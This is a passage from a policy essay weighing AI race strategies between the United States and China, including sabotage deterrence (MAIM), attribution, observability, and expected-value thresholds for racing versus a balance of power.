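The estimate also depends on what counts as sabotage. One reader who commented on Delaney's review put the three premises at 90, 95 and 70 percent, for a combined 60 percent. But the 95 percent was for low-level sabotage such as hacking, even if it did not delay America by six months, and the same reader gave direct strikes only a 20 percent chance. Another commenter thought even 70 percent was too high for the first premise, because Chinese technology executives will always tell party leaders they are only slightly behind.

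### Coercion and miscalculation

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month as the deterrence proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the proposal's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotaging it would be self-defense. The odds depend on how Washington would see an attack, whoever is right about the ethics. An American president is unlikely to accept that hackers who destroyed a data center in Texas were defending China, so the reply doesn't make the United States any more likely to back down.

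Rehman and colleagues also worried that two countries watching each other this closely could start a war over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. That is true if states would attack anyway, which is the point in dispute. If Chinese leaders aren't already thinking about attacking data centers, an American doctrine that treats such attacks as normal could give them the idea.

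Another RAND objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a country whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Let *V* be what a country expects to gain from an undisturbed project, *s* the chance that sabotage ruins it, and *L* the extra loss from being attacked, such as wasted money and the danger of war. The threat deters only if

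*s* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × *V*

If *L* is zero, the threat never works. If *s* is 42 percent, a figure that counts a six-month delay as ruin, *L* has to be about 1.4 times *V* for the threat to work. The danger of nuclear war could easily make *L* that large for a cautious government, but then the government would be deterred mostly by fear of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal would help even against a country that raced regardless, because the country would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They are probably right, but making a race more expensive achieves much less than preventing it.

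### Attribution and reliability

Wildeford and Delaney compare sabotage with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because a country knows who attacked it and can be confident that its retaliation will succeed. They argue that neither is true of attacks on AI, since hackers can imitate another country's methods and a damaged project can recover.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply succeeds on attribution. Before a country attacks a project, it needs to know whose project it is, and China can easily find out who owns a large data center in Arizona.

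Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line, but the leader can't respond sensibly to a warning without knowing who sent it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack, participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Covert sabotage is safer for China than an open attack, but it makes it harder for China to tell Washington what to stop doing.

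The critics are more convincing when they argue that sabotage is unreliable. Nuclear retaliation deters even if only a few warheads get through, but a saboteur has to stop every project that might succeed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Companies can also restart training from a saved copy or move it to another site. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, even Stuxnet, the model for this kind of sabotage, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

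Hendrycks and Khoja respond that huge data centers are hard to protect, and that a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. This makes a long delay plausible, though not a permanent halt. A delay might be enough for China, since losing six months would erase most or all of the current American lead in models if China kept working at full speed. But China might not be able to do so, because America would have strong reason to sabotage Chinese projects in return.

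Fear of the American response might stop China from attacking at all. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings from American generals as evidence that vague threats work, since no rival has taken down the US power grid to find out what would trigger retaliation. But this example supports their critics' case, because the same vague threat could protect data centers. Missiles would be riskier than hacking because, as Delaney notes, the United States apparently couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

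### Red lines and speed

Hendrycks proposes treating fully automated AI research as a red line that would justify sabotage. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because the process might run so fast that a rival couldn't notice it and respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most forecasts, the process would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

The evidence so far favors the view that rivals would have time to notice the leader's progress. The share of Anthropic's research done by Claude grew over several months in 2026, which would have given competent spies time to detect it. AI progress could still speed up suddenly later, and Mazarr points out that a country that got superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the attack.

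But slow progress strengthens the other part of the objection. If AI takes over a few more percent of the research each month, rivals have no obvious day to attack. A company could also leave a few people nominally in charge so that its research never counted as fully automated.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be ambiguous, and they compare it to laws that require people to act "reasonably". Delaney adds that Russia is probably restrained by not knowing exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. These examples show that a vague threshold can deter, but both sides can recognize when an aircraft crosses a border, while most steps toward automated research look like ordinary business. The reply therefore works better for an obvious breakthrough than for the gradual automation seen in 2026.

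### What rivals can observe

AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, published one of the main criticisms a month before it published the reply. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that data centers and chips are poor measures of progress toward superintelligence, because progress can also come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

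Arnold worries about missed breakthroughs and false alarms. Suppose that one in ten large American projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and that Chinese intelligence flags 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, it would flag 8 real bids and 9 ordinary projects, so more than half of the alarms would be false. China could demand stronger evidence before attacking, but would then miss more real bids.

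Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because China would need inspections already in place to know when to carry out the threat. The reply is that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and move on to inspections later. That is reasonable while security at American laboratories is poor, but less so as it improves.

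Arnold's objection mostly holds, though it doesn't clearly raise or lower America's odds. Rivals would miss the signs of some American bids for dominance and fail to stop them, but they would also act on false alarms and attack projects that were never bids.

### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This agrees with Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

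In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interprets the speech as declaring China's intent to dominate the United States in AI. The speech shows ambition, but a government that expects to win has less reason to sabotage its rival. That September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings, which doesn't suggest much alarm either.

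Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese security analysts are as alert to superintelligence as American ones. The analysts may well be, but political leaders don't always listen to experts. A commenter on Delaney's review gives the example of Stalin, whose backing of Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity left Soviet genetics decades behind and so held back the country's biological weapons program.

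Delaney's 70 percent looks much too high as a description of Chinese opinion in late 2026, but it is meant as a forecast, and Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI becomes more powerful. Public statements are also weak evidence of private fears, since a government planning covert sabotage would keep quiet about it. But a government that wanted to deter America would have to tell Washington, and there is no public sign that China has made such a threat.

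### Hacking and preventive attacks

China prepares for sabotage. CSIS calls it the world's most prolific state hacker. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Data centers rely on the same kind of infrastructure. These preparations are good evidence that China could interfere with American AI, but they seem to be for a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

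States have also attacked unfinished weapons programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American campaign against Iran's program as a precedent for their proposal. But none of those targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. The closer precedents are the American decisions not to attack the Soviet and Chinese programs, even when those countries had few or no bombs. Attacking the United States would be far more dangerous for China than those attacks would have been for the United States.

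### Iran's strikes on data centers

On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. An article published by Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones so that one can fail without taking down the rest, but the strikes knocked out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payments were among the services that failed.

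In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). The New York Sun reported that satellite images supported the claim of a new strike, and that Iran's stated reason was the US military's use of AI on Amazon's platform (*Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Hindustan Times reported that Amazon data centers in both countries were still offline (*The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Tangermann (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost their data (*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

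These strikes show that cheap weapons can shut down a data center for longer than the six months in Delaney's second premise. They also weaken Wildeford and Delaney's claim that attacking data centers is unthinkable.

Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence about China. Iran was already at war, and it struck small neighboring states, not the American homeland. It was trying to cause economic pain and punish support for the US military, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Closing a few commercial data centers is also much easier than delaying a whole country's AI development. The strikes fit Delaney's view that China would find it easier to attack American AI if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

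### Wargames and models

Players in wargames do sabotage each other. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers say this has become more of a concern over time. Abecassis reports that covert sabotage between America and China was common in the exercises he knew of, including one based on the AI 2027 scenario. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had never seen it, or even physical strikes, halt AI development.

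RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with game theory. In its simplest model, a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by sabotaging its rival no matter what the rival does, even though both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the model less stable.

Neither kind of evidence is much help in judging the first premise. The organizers of a game about advanced AI have already persuaded the players to take AI seriously, and the players don't risk a real nuclear war. The result of a prisoner's dilemma follows from the payoffs its author chose. The games are more useful for judging reliability. They suggest that low-level sabotage by both sides, with AI still advancing, is more likely than a clean halt.

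### How expecting sabotage changes the race

The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent a bid for dominance. It gives a government less reason to race openly, but it may give that government more reason to race in secret or behind strong defenses. Delaney notes that Washington's best strategy might be not to race *visibly* if it thought China would attack and America would then back down.

A secret project is difficult today because the most advanced AI needs so much hardware, but it may get easier. One of Delaney's commenters points out that if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $4 million in five years. A rival with more hardware could use the same improvements to build a stronger model, but a hidden project might only need one good enough to start automating research.

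Defenses take time to build. If hardening its data centers set America back six months, it would lose as much time as in the attacks Delaney has in mind, and the threat of sabotage alone would have slowed it down. China would also see the construction and know that it had to act before the work was finished. *Against racing to AGI* warns that after that, missiles might be the only threat left. Hardening could therefore make an attack less likely but far more dangerous.

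Better security against theft has a similar drawback. Delaney thinks China might not bother with sabotage if it could stay close behind by stealing American models. Aschenbrenner's lockdown is meant to prevent that theft. If it succeeded, it would improve America's odds of being ahead but give China a stronger reason to attack.

Some of the RAND critics still prefer protection. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and harden their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to discourage attacks by making AI more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone a monopoly, in which case China has little to fear from a well-protected American data center. But if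 automated research could turn a small lead into a monopoly, as Hendrycks argues, China would have good reason to attack before the protection was complete.

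## What odds each proposal needs

To achieve dominance, the United States would have to be ahead in AI, avoid sabotage, keep control of its AI and get decisive power from it. Each of these could be likely on its own while all four together are unlikely. The probabilities and values in the calculations below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

### Four steps in a row

If each step has probability *p*, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of dominance is *p*⁴.

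| Chance of each step (illustration) | Chance of dominance |
|---|---|
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance, American dominance has about a 41 percent chance, though an official who gave those odds would probably consider herself an optimist. Even odds require about 84 percent at every step. One weak step also lowers the total sharply. If three steps have a 90 percent chance each and keeping control has a 50 percent chance, the total is 36 percent.

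People tend to overestimate the odds of chains like this. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. One paid out if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red. The other paid out only if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag that was 90 percent red, with the marble put back after each draw. Most people chose the seven draws, although that bet wins 48 percent of the time and the single draw wins 50 percent.

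Adding detail to a forecast can make it sound more likely when it should make it sound less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year, and another group for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher figure, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Readers can likewise overestimate the odds of a detailed story about how America wins the AI race.

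### When a race beats a balance of power

Whether 41 percent is good enough depends on the alternative. Let American dominance be worth 1, a lasting balance of power *b*, and everything else 0, including Chinese dominance and human extinction. If deterrence fails with probability *d*, choosing it is worth (1 − *d*) × *b*. A race is worth its chance of success, so it is the better choice only if

P(dominance) > (1 − *d*) × *b*

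With *d* = 0.2, someone who values a balance at 0.7 should race only if the chance of dominance is above 56 percent, or about 87 percent per step. For someone who values it at 0.3, the threshold is 24 percent, or 70 percent per step. Two officials can therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about racing, because one finds a powerful China more acceptable than the other does.

The formula assumes that failed deterrence leaves America with nothing. If America could still race after a collapse, with the same odds as today, *d* would drop out of the formula, and the odds of winning a race now would have to exceed *b*. The thresholds would rise to 70 and 30 percent.

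Delaney compares the same options by multiplying the chance of solving alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) by the value of the future that follows. Suppose that chance is 50 percent in a race and 80 percent in a long joint slowdown. A future dominated by America would then have to be worth at least 1.6 times as much as one shared with China to justify racing, even if America were certain to win.

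Valuing dominance at 1 also assumes that it would be good for Americans. Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt this in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that an AI strong enough to overpower other countries would give whoever controlled it similar power at home, which checks and balances might not survive. If dominance had a 20 percent chance of ending American democracy, and were worth 0 in that case, the threshold would rise from 56 percent to 70 percent. This objection matters especially for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want America or its coalition to win in order to protect democracy.

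Counting extinction as 0 makes it no worse than losing to China, and many people would disagree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives extinction a separate value. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for both sides, where *C* can be greater than 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win but adds a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

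Suppose that America would win 75 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice, and that losing safely is worth 0.2. With the lowest level of technological uncertainty the paper plots, its formulas give these results:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| United States | *C* above 0.04 | *C* above 2.9 |
| China | *C* above 2.1 | *C* above 10.8 |

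America, as the favorite, has little reason to cut corners if China has stopped. China has much more reason, since racing is its best chance of overtaking. A mutual pause is therefore stable only if Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as winning would be good. If that ratio is between 2.1 and 2.9, each country would pause only if it trusted the other to do so.

Someone who believes a catastrophe would end humanity could easily put *C* above 2.9. In the model, a pause can serve a country's own interests, but neither government necessarily sees it that way. The model treats the contest as a single decision and leaves out how each side would check on the other. Two of the paper's seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

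### When a national AGI project is worth the risk

The Commission's proposal needs a different test, because America is already developing AI and a national project would only change its chance of winning. Suppose a project raises that chance from 75 to 85 percent, and that China wins otherwise. Suppose also that an American win is worth 1, a Chinese win 0.2 and a catastrophe 0.

- without the project: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80
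- with the project: 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.88

If the project also adds a chance *x* of catastrophe, its value falls to 0.88 × (1 − *x*). It is worth having only if

*x* < 1 − 0.80 / 0.88 ≈ 9 percentage points

The limit doesn't rise much for people who dread a Chinese victory. Someone who thinks a Chinese win would be as bad as extinction should accept only about 12 points of added risk, because the project prevents one Chinese win in ten attempts. The limit is about 4 points if a Chinese win is worth 0.6, or if it is worth 0.2 and a catastrophe is as bad as an American win is good.

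Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, citing the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". On these numbers, a project that added that much risk would fail the test for nearly everyone. So would a project responsible for all of the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing. But American companies are already racing, so the project should be judged only on the risk it adds to theirs, and a well-run project might even reduce the total.

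The size of the promised gain matters most in the calculation. If the project raised America's chance of winning by 5 points instead of 10, the limit on added catastrophe risk would fall to about 5 points. On Aschenbrenner's premises, government-level security could raise America's chance of leading from 36 to 73 percent, even at the cautious end of the range. If leading meant winning, a project with that effect would be worth it even if it added 37 points of catastrophe risk.

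Aschenbrenner would presumably reject that bargain, since he wants a long lead partly to make AI safer. But a lead lowers the risk only if the government that holds it wants to use it for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would. They find that the Trump administration has announced the goal of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

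### The four proposals compared

The table applies the two tests to the four proposals. A blank cell means that the text supports no number.

| Proposal | What the text states | Range that follows | What the advice needs (illustration) | Step that carries the argument | What would reverse the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's lockdown and Project | The West is well ahead by default, but China catches up without tight security | Being ahead: above 50% with security, below 50% without | Over a 14% chance of dominance | Being ahead | China keeps up without stealing, or a balance of power becomes durable |
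| The Commission's AGI program | America leads in most of what AI needs | | Under 9 points of added catastrophe risk for a 10-point gain | Being ahead | China responds with a crash program, or the added risk exceeds the limit |
| Amodei's entente | Success is "perhaps not even likely" | | Over a 24% chance of dominance, plus a 40% chance of a settlement | Rivals choosing to join | Rivals refuse to join however far behind they are |
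| MAIM | Losing control is "highly likely" at full speed | Dominance: at most 20% | A race with under a 56% chance of dominance, or under 24% if a balance is worth 0.3 | Not being stopped, and keeping control | Control becomes reliable and sabotage doesn't work |

Aschenbrenner's advice to race requires less optimism about American dominance than his tone suggests. Situational Awareness calls the odds of a good enough safety treaty "slim", which probably means below 20 percent. If a balance of power had a 20 percent chance of lasting and was worth 0.7, racing would be the better choice if the chance of dominance was above 14 percent, or 61 percent per step. He could have serious doubts about every step and still recommend racing. But if better ways of checking on rivals gave a balance an 80 percent chance of lasting, the threshold would rise to 56 percent, which could undermine his advice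 even if the American lead stayed the same.

The entente can also succeed if rivals join it. Suppose a voluntary settlement is worth 0.8 and has a 40 percent chance, so it contributes 0.32. The coalition then needs only an additional 24 percent chance of dominance to match deterrence's value of 0.56. If rivals would never join, it needs a 56 percent chance. Amodei's pessimism is therefore compatible with his advice, provided he thinks a settlement is a real possibility.

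For MAIM, the loss-of-control claim is enough to keep a full-speed race below both thresholds, but only if the standoff is likely to last. Suppose the standoff had a 25 percent chance of lasting, which is Delaney's figure for all three premises about sabotage. With a balance worth 0.7, the threshold would be 17.5 percent, and a race with a 20 percent chance of success would be slightly better. Delaney wasn't estimating how long a standoff would last, so this is only a stress test, but it shows that Hendrycks and colleagues have to defend the claim that deterrence would last as well as the claim that racing is dangerous.

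### Steps that depend on one another

When the four steps influence one another, each probability should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people often fail to adjust the later numbers enough. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, he put Trump's chance at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his odds at the later ones should rise.

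AI could work the same way if the steps share a cause, such as a competent government. Suppose each step has a 95 percent chance under a competent government and a 65 percent chance under an incompetent one, and the two kinds of government are equally likely. Each step then has an average chance of 80 percent, but the chance of dominance is 50 percent, compared with 41 percent if the steps were independent.

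Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect the opposite. The case for racing depends on superintelligence bringing a sudden military leap, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere in time. But a sudden leap also raises the risks of sabotage and of losing control. Rivals might hold back from sabotage if they didn't understand the danger, couldn't see the project or thought they could win themselves, but in that last case America might lose.

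Suppose a sudden leap and gradual progress are equally likely:

| Illustration | Sudden leap | Gradual progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US is ahead | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rivals don't stop it | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| It keeps control | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| AI yields decisive power | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Dominance | 12% | 19% | 15% |

Multiplying the averages in the last column would give 20 percent, which is too high. The favorable numbers come from different futures, and America can't have both the military power of a sudden leap and the safety of gradual progress. This tension is specific to the AI race, so it is probably a better guide than Silver's mistake about Trump. But a competent government would improve the odds at several steps, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

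### Authors who write to persuade

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". That March he co-authored the paper warning against a bid for AI dominance. The two positions are compatible if winning means being more competitive without seeking a monopoly. But his company also sold AI to the Pentagon, including a $249 million deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of his private forecast.

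Claims about a race are especially unreliable as evidence of anyone's odds because people use them to support opposite policies. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. Anthropic uses the race to argue for keeping chips from China, while David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Transformer has its own interests and discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

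Knowing an author's interests helps readers judge a claim only if those interests bear on it. Aschenbrenner's fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, industries that could profit from a building boom whether or not America wins. His investments are a reason to distrust his dates for AGI, but less of a reason to distrust his forecast of an American lead. Statements that weaken an author's own case, such as Amodei's doubt that liberal democracy will triumph, deserve more trust.

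Insincerity also affects the break-even odds less than the implied odds. Under the first set of assumptions, a race needs a 56 percent chance of success whatever the motives of the person recommending it. Readers can judge whether the odds are that good without knowing what an author privately believes.

### Forecasts that change the race

Forecasting an AI race could help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that race rhetoric might raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

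History partly supports this. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) describes how the supposed missile gap led American experts to urge a crash program in the late 1950s. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and America had about forty. Fear of a Nazi bomb motivated many Manhattan Project scientists, although Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. The Soviet Union then stole the project's secrets and so got its own bomb sooner.

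In both cases America raced against an opponent that was far behind or had dropped out, and so developed dangerous weapons sooner. Neither case shows that a forecast alone made the other side race, since the Soviet Union was responding to an actual American bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew about the German program. Better intelligence would have helped them more than a general suspicion of claims that a rival is racing.

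Two years of American talk about an AI race have produced no visible crash program in China. Transformer reports that Beijing's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, that the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it, and that the government hasn't tried to centralize computing power. But the talk has had smaller effects. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that Washington's declared race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

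An actual American project would be much harder for Beijing to ignore. In the earlier example, a Chinese response turned a 10-point gain in America's chance of winning into a 5-point loss, from 75 to 70 percent. On those numbers, the project improves America's odds only if the chance of a response is below two in three. If the project also adds 5 points of catastrophe risk, the chance of a response must be below about 32 percent for it to be worthwhile. The Commission's advice therefore depends on a forecast of Chinese behavior that its report doesn't include.

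Some forecasts are meant to prevent what they predict. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to tighten security, so he predicted that they would leak their secrets, and he would have been pleased to be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues would also be pleased if the sabotage they predict never happened, provided that their prediction had kept governments from bidding for dominance.
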